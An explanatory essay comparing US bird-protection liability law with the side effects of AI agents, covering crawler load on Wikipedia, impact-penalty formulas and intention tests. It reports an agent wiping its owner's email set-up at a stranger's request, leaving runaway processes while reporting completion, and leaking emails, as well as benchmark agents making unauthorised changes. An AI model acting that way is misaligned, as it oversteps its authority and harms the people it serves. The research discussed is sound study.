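A separate statute already provides a system of this kind for eagles. The Service may issue a permit for incidental deaths only if the deaths are compatible with preserving eagles, are necessary to protect an interest in a particular locality, are not the purpose of the activity, and could not practicably be avoided. The applicant must reduce deaths as far as practicable and pay to offset the rest. In return, the permit protects the applicant from enforcement for deaths within the permitted limits.

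These permits were slow to obtain. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Fish and Wildlife Service Seeks Feedback on Streamlining Eagle Permit Process* (2021) describes a proposal for a general eagle permit modelled on the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits for work in wetlands. The Service introduced a general permit in 2024, then stopped issuing it to wind farms in early 2025. National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026) reports that wind farms received no general permits for about a year, then 34 in the last two weeks of January 2026. The Service resumed without explanation a few weeks after wind and solar developers sued. Power line operators could get eagle permits throughout the pause.

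During the halt, Interior ordered the Service to refer violations of the eagle statute for possible prosecution. Some developers said in a court declaration that the Service had refused to process their applications and then sent them enforcement letters for not having permits. They also said the Service used to leave wind farms alone if the operators followed best practices, but was now seeking penalties from such operators, often based on deaths they had reported themselves. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are true, companies that did what officials had asked for years now face penalties because officials changed their minds.

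An Interior spokesperson told Doyle that wind farms under-report dead eagles, "most likely by orders of magnitude", because companies without permits face penalties if they report them. That is a good argument for making permits easy to get, but Interior was not doing so at the time.

### A rule in officials' hands

The eagle dispute illustrates the main objection to broad liability with selective enforcement. People had to follow a rule that was roughly "heed the Service's warnings and take reasonable precautions". It appeared in guidelines, letters and plea agreements but not in the statute, and officials could change it without asking Congress or a court. A law-following AI agent that read only the Act would not find this rule, and one that had learned it from Director's Order 225 would have been out of date in March 2025.

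Defenders of the old practice say it worked. Truthout's article on industry lobbying reports that federal wildlife officials got oil companies to put nets over their waste pits by threatening to prosecute them, and credits this with saving millions of birds. Terry Grosz, who ran the Service's law enforcement in the Rocky Mountain region from 1981 to 1998, said that officials "needed the criminal statutes" to force companies to comply. That figure of millions is plausible over several decades, since pits still kill between 500,000 and a million birds a year, but it is not a measurement. The argument is strongest for nets and pipe caps, which cost little and which a company might neglect simply because nobody made it think about them. ESI's conduct suggests that the threat was much less effective where the precaution was expensive.

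The 2017 opinion lifted the threat for more than two and a half years, which provides a rough test of its effect. Friedman (2019) reported in the New York Times article *A Trump Policy ‘Clarification’ All but Ends Punishment for Bird Deaths* that dozens of bird-protection efforts had lapsed. One state dropped its plan for an island for nesting birds after officials advised that such measures were now "purely voluntary". Internal emails described in Truthout's *The Trump Administration Has Thrown Out Protections for Migratory Birds* showed that wildlife agents declined to pursue cases because of the opinion.

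This is fairly good evidence that some precautions depended on the threat of prosecution. But officials also discouraged businesses and local governments from protecting birds, according to The Rural Blog's (2020) summary of Friedman's findings, so some of the abandoned projects might have continued if officials had only stopped prosecuting. The reports describe efforts that lapsed, but do not include how many companies kept their nets in place or whether more birds died.

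After the reversal of April 2025, the American Bird Conservancy warned in *Weakened Migratory Bird Treaty Act Is a Major Setback for Wildlife Conservation* that energy companies no longer had any incentive to take precautions. That prediction went too far, because the eagle statute, state rules and the risk of a charge from a later administration all remained.

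## Side effects of AI agents and attempts to penalise them

Like the companies whose equipment killed birds, AI systems now cause harm that nobody intended. A *side effect* is a change a system causes that is neither its goal nor a means to that goal. Users can easily miss an AI agent's side effects because the agent has often also finished the task.

### Crawlers on public websites

AI companies collect training data with web crawlers, programs that fetch one page after another. The load that crawlers put on websites is a well-documented case of diffuse harm. Crawlers are much simpler than AI agents, but agents that browse the web also fetch pages.

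The Wikimedia Foundation is the charity that runs Wikipedia. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, three of its staff, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), describe a large rise in demand since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons. IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure* reports that the bandwidth used to download these files grew by 50 percent from January 2024, and attributes the growth to bots rather than human readers.

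Bots also cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from cached copies. Crawlers visit obscure pages too, so more of their requests go through to the main data centre. In a presentation on bot traffic, Wikimedia attributed 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic to bots. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's page view would be more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive. This is only a rough guide, because the 65 percent includes bots that reach the content in other ways. Wikimedia also reported constant disruption and a high workload for the staff who maintain the servers.

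Reading public pages is ordinarily lawful, and Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* notes that the files are openly licensed. This kind of harm was foreseeable, since anyone who builds a crawler knows that each request uses somebody's server. But an operator could see only its own requests, not the total load, at least until the foundation published its figures in April 2025. The foundation bore the cost, and Engadget warned that the traffic could slow pages for readers. Operators could have fetched pages more slowly and kept their copies instead of downloading the same files again.

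Smaller sites have fewer ways to respond. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar trouble at open source software projects, including the development platform SourceHut. Some companies have sued over crawling, but Techdirt points out that lawsuits are impractical for such projects.

### An agent that reset its owner's email

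In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several AI agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. One of them, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, told Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep it secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it.

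Ash had no tool for deleting email. When Natalie pressed, it offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email set-up on its machine, and Chris had to reinstall it. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Chris had given Ash control of the account, so Ash did not break into anything, and deleting an email is a normal job for an assistant. The loss of working email was a side effect, because nobody wanted it and it did nothing to remove the message. It harmed Chris, and it was plainly foreseeable, as Ash's own word for the reset suggests. Ash could have consulted Chris first or, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, asked Natalie to change her password. However, the work was not fully permitted, because Natalie had no authority over Chris's account.

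Ash did less harm in response to a more ordinary request. A researcher asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs that would run for ever and reported that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop, but it left the first two programs running. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. That is a trivial expense for one owner, but it could add up for a company with thousands of agents.

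Some of the study's other incidents were wrongs but not side effects. For example, Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who had no right to them. The researcher had asked for exactly this, so the remedy is to check who is asking.

The researchers were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how common they are. Two benchmarks from late 2026 come closer to measuring their frequency.

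### How often agents change things nobody asked them to

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with what the agent did. The agent changed something that was not on the list in 15.2 percent of all runs and 12.8 percent of successful runs, so checking only whether it had done the job would have missed some of these changes. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent fails if it also comments on a linked internal ticket.

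These agents exceeded their instructions but used only the access they had been given, so this is not unauthorised access to someone else's system. The test also does not measure harm, and a stray comment on a ticket may cause none.

Many of the unauthorised changes followed unclear requests. When two emails fitted the user's description, for example, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. The models made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on ambiguous tasks like this, compared with 4.1 percent of successful runs on clear tasks. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 percent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

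*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 150 coding tasks. In its main example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run again without adding them twice. The agent's script emptied the source file after copying it, so that a second run would find nothing to add. This met the request but erased data that the user had not asked it to change. On average, the models completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the specific harm being tested for. Even the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed the task but caused the harm in 51 percent of cases.

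These rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Chen and colleagues had language models reword ordinary tasks until an agent did something harmful, then chose 150 of the 1,046 versions that had led to harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, used a similar approach. Its scoring guide favoured instructions that had both a safe and an unsafe reading over those most naturally read as safe. The coding result is still worrying, because the researchers found these tasks using weaker models, and stronger models did the same harm more than half the time.

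### Paying the robot to leave the vase alone

Researchers worked on side effects long before agents of this kind existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance.

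"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, but did not treat all change as bad. The paper said that harm to other people's interests is what ultimately matters, and that a side effect everyone likes is not a problem.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring an agent's effect on its environment by *relative reachability*. This measure compares the agent's situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and averages how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach. Moving a chair incurs a small penalty because the agent can move it back. Breaking a vase incurs a larger one because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

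Some earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline. An agent that had broken one vase could no longer return, so it received the maximum penalty and had no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more. The California pesticide ruling had a similar flaw, because it treated one spraying flight as one offence however many ducks died.

### A formula and an example

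*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised this idea as *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue them, but it is penalised for any action that changes how well it could. The goals can even be random, because spilling paint, for example, makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designer wanted but forgot to specify.

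The agent receives this adjusted reward:

**R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]**

- *s* is the current state of the environment, and *a* is the action that the agent is considering.
- *R(s, a)* is the ordinary reward for the task.
- *∅* is the action of doing nothing.
- *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
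- *Σ* means adding up over all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both count as positive.
- *λ* (lambda) is a number that the designer chooses to set the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals and can go through the vase or around it. The numbers in the table are invented and, for simplicity, each route counts as a single action and λ is 0.5.

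| | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Goal 1: display flowers | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Goal 2: keep the floor dry | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Goal 3: reach the window soon | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Change divided by 20, the total for doing nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

Without the penalty, the robot would break the vase to gain an extra 0.1. The penalty makes going around better, but only when λ is between about 0.18 and 18. Below that range the robot breaks the vase, and above it the robot does nothing.

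### Results in simple worlds

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, which are simulated worlds of a few dozen squares. Their agent behaved correctly in all five, while an agent using relative reachability did so in three and an agent with no penalty in two. But Turner's agent had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error passed four and failed the one in which it was supposed to leave its off-switch alone. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used the same baseline as their method and also counted increases, so the experiment mainly supports those two choices.

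Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the method in a harder setting, the game SafeLife, where coloured cells live and die by fixed rules and patterns can change chaotically. They rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward. On one of the four tasks, the method cut side effects to about 28 percent of what the same agent caused without a penalty. On another, where new cells appeared at random, it cut them to 39 percent, and the agent earned 11 percent more reward. On the third it cut them only to about three quarters, and on the fourth to 63 percent, with the agent also earning less reward. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

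These are good results for a method that had no information about which cells mattered, but a game is much simpler than an office network. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that such measures have worked only in fairly simple environments, partly because they require observing the state of the environment. An agent on the internet can observe very little of what it affects.

### What designers use for language-model agents

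Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the formula but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker language models. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without reducing the agent's reward. Their method raises λ after a violation and lowers it when there is none, so the agent would become less and less cautious if its operator never looked for harm.

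Most other precautions for these agents don't use a general measure of impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), for example, describes rules that give each action only the access it needs, filters that block hard-to-reverse actions, and advisory labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

Designers can also tell the agent to ask before it acts. In a follow-up to the office test, using 115 tasks and three models, seeking confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent but also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. That is a large loss for routine work, but probably worth accepting before an agent deletes anything. Confirmation also has to come from the right person. Ash asked before it reset the email account, but it asked Natalie, who was the wrong person to approve the reset.

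These precautions suit concentrated harms. A filter on irreversible actions might well have saved Chris's email set-up, but it would not have stopped a crawler, because fetching a page leaves nothing to reverse. The office test's scoring also ignores actions that only read data, so an agent that overloaded a website by reading it would get a perfect score for side effects. A general penalty might in principle do better with diffuse harm, but only if its designers can solve two problems.

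### Compared with what?

The penalty measures a difference from a baseline, and a poor baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with two conveyor belts. On one, a plate of sushi moves towards a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be an irreversible change. On the other belt, a vase is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

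Turner and colleagues avoided both errors by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this baseline can remove an agent's incentive to undo the effects of its earlier actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase indoors. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty.

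Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the baseline is inaction, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car while driving, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

An agent in charge of a refinery's open oil tank would have the same problem. If it does nothing tonight, the tank stays open and ducks may drown. Leaving the tank open matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero. Putting a net over the tank would be a change, and the formula penalises changes in both directions, so it could even penalise the agent for saving the ducks. Turner and colleagues counted increases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to achieve its goals. But as a result, their formula treats omissions much as Judge Jones did in the CITGO case,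 when she held that nobody takes a bird by failing to act.

A designer could instead use a netted tank as the baseline, so that the agent is penalised for leaving the tank open. That would work, but the designer would first have to decide what a careful operator does with an oil tank, and then make a similar decision for every other task, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. In law, deciding what a careful operator would do means setting a standard of reasonable care, which the formula cannot supply.

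### Harm that many agents cause together

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the penalty protects the agent's own options, not other people's. This would not have mattered much in Ash's case, because Ash also lost the use of the email account, and the penalty would have counted the reset if any auxiliary goal involved email. But a crawler loses almost nothing when Wikipedia slows down for readers or an engineer has to work through the night, so the penalty would barely count those harms.

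Even if the designer included other people's interests among the auxiliary goals, each agent would still calculate its penalty alone, which is not always a mistake. Suppose the thirty oil tanks have covers that an agent opens every night, with the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a death per tank. Q values are averages over possible outcomes, so the penalty for each opening is a thousandth of the penalty for a certain death. Over a year, the total penalty equals that for about eleven certain deaths, which is the expected number of deaths. In practice, though, the agent has to estimate the Q values, and its estimates may be too rough to reflect a one-in-a-thousand difference.

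The calculation fails when the harm depends on how many agents act at once. Suppose a website stops working when demand exceeds its capacity, and 2,000 crawlers each use 0.1 percent of that capacity. Together they demand twice what the site can supply. Each crawler compares fetching pages with doing nothing while the other 1,999 carry on. The site is down in both cases, so every crawler's penalty is zero no matter how large λ is.

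If one developer ran all 2,000 crawlers, it could compare the whole fleet with no fleet, much as Judge Babcock assessed the Moon Lake power company's whole network rather than a single pole. The penalty would then be large. But if ten developers ran 200 crawlers each and one withdrew its entire fleet, the remaining 1,800 would still demand 180 percent of the website's capacity, so that developer's penalty would again be zero. The developers would have to agree on a joint limit, or the website would have to impose one. Only the website's staff, who already have to deal with the overload, can see the total load.

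## Whether an AI agent can aim at a harm, and who answers for it

The directed-at reading of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act separates harm that someone aims at from harm that is only a byproduct, much as computer scientists separate an agent's goals and means from its side effects. Judges developed that reading for people, so when a company leaves a decision to software, a court might have to ask whether the software aimed at a bird and, if so, whether that aim counts against the company.

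### Purpose and knowledge

The Model Penal Code treats purpose and knowledge as separate mental states and ranks both above recklessness and negligence, as Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent*. A person causes a death purposely if it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it.

For serious crimes, the difference between purpose and knowledge often has little effect on guilt. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, mention a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on the plane. He would be just as happy if everyone on board survived, so killing them is not his purpose. He is still a murderer under the Code, because killing knowingly is murder too.

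The directed-at reading gives the difference much more weight. In 2018 guidance that Caproni quoted, the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote that the landowner's knowledge that the owl chicks in the barn would die "is not relevant". Its 2026 directive on endangered species treats bats in a felled tree the same way.

Moral philosophers have long defended a similar distinction under the doctrine of *double effect*. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises the doctrine as permitting an action if the person intends its good effects, does not intend the bad effects as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. The directed-at reading lacks the last condition, so it allows a landowner to demolish the barn for a trivial reason. This makes it more permissive than the moral doctrine that would best support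 it.

### Whether aim is part of the act

Jones in CITGO, and later the Interior Department's lawyers, presented the directed-at reading as a limit on the prohibited act, which let them keep strict liability. This argument has some merit, because hunting is an act, not a state of mind, even though nobody can describe it without mentioning what the hunter is after. Caproni accepted that any activity directed at birds involves some intent, because the person must intend to interact with the bird in some way, but she thought this fell short of an intent to take or kill.

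The argument is weaker for "kill", which doesn't imply an aim. Suppose two landowners open identical valves to drain identical ponds, one to save on maintenance and the other to get rid of the birds, and the chicks nesting in the reeds die at both. Under the directed-at reading, only the second landowner has committed a crime. A court can tell the two apart only by finding out why each opened the valve, which is a question about their mental states, even if lawyers treat it as part of the act. The offence would still be strict about the species of bird, but the prosecutor would have to prove a purpose.

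A court can usually tell what a hunter was aiming at from where the shotgun was pointed. When software opens a valve, the act itself doesn't show what the software was trying to do, so a court would need another way to tell.

### Draining a pond

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's land, and its only objective is to save money. In this example, with invented figures, a pond costs $10,000 a year to maintain and would cost $2,000 to drain. The agent forecasts that draining the pond now will kill forty chicks that cannot yet fly, and it drains the pond.

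Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing the action an agent took with another that it could have taken. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for it, had the alternative been certain to cause that outcome too. In symbols, an agent that does *a* instead of *a′* intends outcome *o* if

**U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)**

where *U* measures how well the result meets the agent's objective. The full definition averages over uncertain results and allows for several reasons at once. It counts only the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, so that a side effect cannot slip in beside a real reason.

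In another version of the example, the pond costs nothing to keep, but a buyer will pay $30,000 for the site this week if no protected birds are nesting there. The agent drains the pond so that the chicks die and the sale can go ahead.

| Agent's reason | Outcome guaranteed if it keeps the pond | Value of draining | Value of keeping, with the guarantee | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting costs | The chicks die | −$2,000 | −$10,000 | No |
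| Cutting costs | Spending falls to $2,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | Yes |
| Selling the site | The chicks die | $28,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough test is whether the agent would have acted if its action had made no difference to the outcome. It gives the same answers and is easier to apply. If the chicks had been certain to survive, the cost-cutting agent would still have drained the pond. The agent with a buyer would not have, because it would have spent $2,000 and lost the sale; the chicks' deaths were its means of making the money. Under the directed-at reading, the deaths are therefore incidental when the agent is cutting costs and look like a taking when it is clearing the site, although its forecast was equally certain in both cases.

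Whether an agent intended a harm also depends on how someone models the chain of causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the causal model represents hitting the man and his death separately, a bystander who diverts the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model treats them as one event, she intended his death.

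A lawyer could do the same with the pond in the version with the buyer, by arguing that draining it wrecked the nests, and that the loss of the nests both cleared the site and killed the chicks. The deaths would then be a side effect again. This argument would help less under the directed-at reading than in a murder trial, because the 2017 Interior opinion also covers actions whose purpose is to take nests. But it shows that people must agree on the facts before a formal definition can decide a case.

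### Blame for what nobody intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think that an unintended harm is a blameless one. They measure blame separately, by comparing what the agent did with each alternative:

**blame = (increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N**

*N* is larger than the cost of any option, and the smaller it is, the more cost excuses the agent. The agent's blame is the highest score from any alternative.

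Keeping the pond would have saved the chicks but cost the company $8,000 more than draining it. If *N* is $12,000, that gives a score of about 0.33. If the agent could instead have waited until August, when the chicks would have flown, for an extra $1,500, the score rises to 0.875. Having a cheap precaution available makes the agent's decision much worse, even though its reason for draining the pond is the same. The probabilities can also differ from the ones the agent believed. For a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

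This measure fits the bird prosecutions far better than intention does, since most defendants had ignored a warning and failed to take an available precaution. Like a side-effect penalty, it is less useful for harm that many agents cause together. Suppose many fishermen each justifiably believe that the others will overfish. Each can expect his own restraint to change nothing, so each one's blame is close to zero even though the fish stock collapses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this disconcerting. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but leave open how to divide that blame among them.

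### Testing software for an aim

A court cannot rerun a landowner's decision with the birds' survival guaranteed, but an investigator might be able to run this kind of test on software. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised taking the aspirin. They took the change as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

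Another of their tests was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness. An investigator who told the pond agent that the chicks would survive would have the same problem, because the message would also draw the agent's attention to the chicks. Repeating the test with different wording would help if the company had kept the same version of the software.

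### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using software. Ayres and Balkin propose relying on objective standards, which the law already applies to people and organisations whose thoughts courts cannot know. This would avoid most of the question of whether an AI agent can aim at a harm.

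They propose two ways to do this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If the law is already stricter than that, as with strict liability, that stricter rule should apply to software too.

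Their main argument is that the law considers a defendant's state of mind in order to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent or valuable conduct. For example, a person who fears a lawsuit over an honest mistake may stop speaking about public figures. Software has no liberty to protect, and a legal threat does not frighten it into silence.

This is persuasive about the software but less so about its owner, who can fear punishment. The presumption would also have an odd effect on the bird Act. In Texas, a human manager who drained the pond to save money would not have taken the chicks under the Act. If a court presumed that an agent intended every foreseeable death, the company would be guilty because it had used software for the same job. Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from getting a *lower* duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent, which is a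 good principle but doesn't require imposing a higher duty. Criminal courts also distrust such presumptions when the defendant is human. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do.

Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin dismiss machine intention too quickly. They assigned an AI agent to build a web server and sabotaged its environment with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent often changed its method but never changed its objective, even when it gave up. Courts infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people, and Gervais and Nay think courts could do the same for software.

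Fifty trials of one programming task are weak evidence, since an agent that changed its objective 2 percent of the time would still have more than a one-in-three chance of never doing so in fifty trials. The experiment also measured only what the agent was working towards, while cases like the pond depend on whether the agent would treat a harm along the way as a means or a by-product. Ward and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to measuring this.

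Ayres and Balkin have a good reply, because their conclusion does not depend on software lacking goals. Even if engineers could measure every agent's goal exactly, an agent would still have no liberty for a subjective standard to protect, and responsibility would still belong to the people who chose to use it. Gervais and Nay agree with much of this, since they also want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to people and companies and oppose making software a legal person. Measured goals are most useful as evidence against the operator, because a company that has watched its agent repeatedly get around obstacles can hardly call the next workaround unforeseeable.

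### Who would be charged

The Act's penalties apply to people and companies, not software, so a prosecutor would charge the company that used the agent. This is fairly simple under the wider reading of the Act. In Denver, the government would have to prove that the company killed the chicks by draining the pond and could have foreseen their deaths. The agent's stored forecast would be strong evidence that the deaths were foreseeable. Because the offence is one of strict liability, the government would not have to prove that the software or anyone else had a particular state of mind.

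Strict liability helps a prosecutor less under the directed-at reading, because the prosecutor must still show that somebody aimed at the birds. Suppose the agent drained the pond to clear the site for a buyer, and the company's staff had told it only to sell the land and never heard about the chicks. If a human site manager had done the same thing within the scope of her job, courts could have treated her purpose as the company's, as they have in corporate prosecutions since 1909. But agency law defines an agent as a person, so a court would have to extend the rule to software. If it refused, a company could have birds killed deliberately without any legal person having aimed at them. Ayres and Balkin's principle about replacing humans applies well here, so the company should answer for the agent's aim as it would have answered for the manager's.

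Deciding which company or person to charge may be harder. One firm may train the model, another adapt it and a third offer it to users. The landowner is the obvious defendant for a drained pond, but the owner of an agent on the internet may be hard to find. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no such person behind it, and making the agent a legal person would not supply one. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A court could fine such a company for killing birds, but the fine would have little effect if the company had no money.

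An agent could also hire someone to open the valve. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer people small paid jobs, such as delivering a Pepsi in Barcelona. Under the wider reading, a worker who drained the pond for an agent would have helped to kill the chicks. His best defence would be that nobody had told him about the nests and he could not have seen them.

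### Proposals for strict liability

Krook wants to make both users and the workers whom agents hire strictly liable for commonly known risks. He would add offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. The limit to commonly known risks is much like the foreseeability rule that the Tenth Circuit applied to oilfield equipment, and under both, the result can depend on how broadly a court describes the risk. A court could describe it as agents sometimes exceeding their instructions, which is common knowledge, or as this agent draining a pond in nesting season, which is not.

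A US Senate bill from December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have made people strictly liable for certain breaches of securities law involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A reasonable-steps defence turns strict liability into something close to negligence, except that the defendant has to show he was careful.

Gervais and Nay would mostly reserve criminal law for fault. They would punish a company that knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and deploys an agent anyway, and would let courts treat a deliberate refusal to test the agent as knowledge of the risk. They also suggest narrow offences for creating such risks, even when no harm follows. Otherwise they prefer civil damages and regulation, because a conviction expresses moral blame and loses credibility when courts stretch the idea of a guilty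 mind too far. They warn that broad offences could discourage innovation.

There is also a practical case against strict liability, because it cannot make people more careful about behaviour they cannot predict. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for agents that act at great speed and make decisions people cannot interpret. Companies would then respond to the threat of liability mainly by using fewer agents. Ayres and Balkin would not regard this as a defect, since they want companies to bear the costs of choosing to use AI. Their argument is a good one for civil damages, which make the operator pay for the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. It is weaker for criminal fines such as FMC's, which compensate nobody.

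Strict liability also gives companies a reason not to keep their agents' forecasts, just as it gives utilities a reason not to search for carcasses. A cautious lawyer might advise the company in Denver to stop storing its agent's forecasts. With a reasonable-steps defence, the company would have a reason to keep them, because it could use them to prove that its agent usually waited until August.

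## Five rules for unintended harm, tested on driverless cars and web crawlers

A court decides who is liable after a death, but a company has to instruct its agent beforehand. The bird cases suggest at least five rules it could give the agent. The table pairs each rule with the closest ruling or policy. Nobody wrote these rules for software, so their wording is inferred, as is their application to cars and crawlers except where a named author makes the point.

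| Rule | Instruction to the agent | Closest source in bird law |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | Avoid any act that may kill a protected bird | The widest reading of the Act, with pure strict liability |
| Foresight | Avoid harm that you can foresee or that somebody has warned you about | Apollo Energies (2010) |
| Aim | Avoid only harm that you aim at | CITGO (2015) and the 2017 Interior opinion |
| Care | Act, but take reasonable precautions | Director's Order 225 (2021) |
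| Permit | Act within an authorised limit and make good the damage | Permits for incidental eagle deaths |

Driverless cars are a good test of these rules, because a single trip is very unlikely to kill a bird but a large fleet almost certainly kills some every day.

### The chance of hitting a bird

Vehicles kill an estimated 89 million to 340 million birds a year in the United States, according to Loss, Will and Marra's *Estimation of Bird-Vehicle Collision Mortality on U.S. Roads*. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Threats to Birds* (2021) repeats the estimate. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles in 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026), so vehicles kill about 27 to 102 birds per million miles. The true rate may be a little higher, because the bird estimate dates from 2014, when Americans drove about 9 percent less.

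At those rates, a five-mile trip has about a 0.013 to 0.051 percent chance of killing a bird. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of trips, then the chance that a trip kills nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* trips kill nothing is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

**chance of at least one death = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

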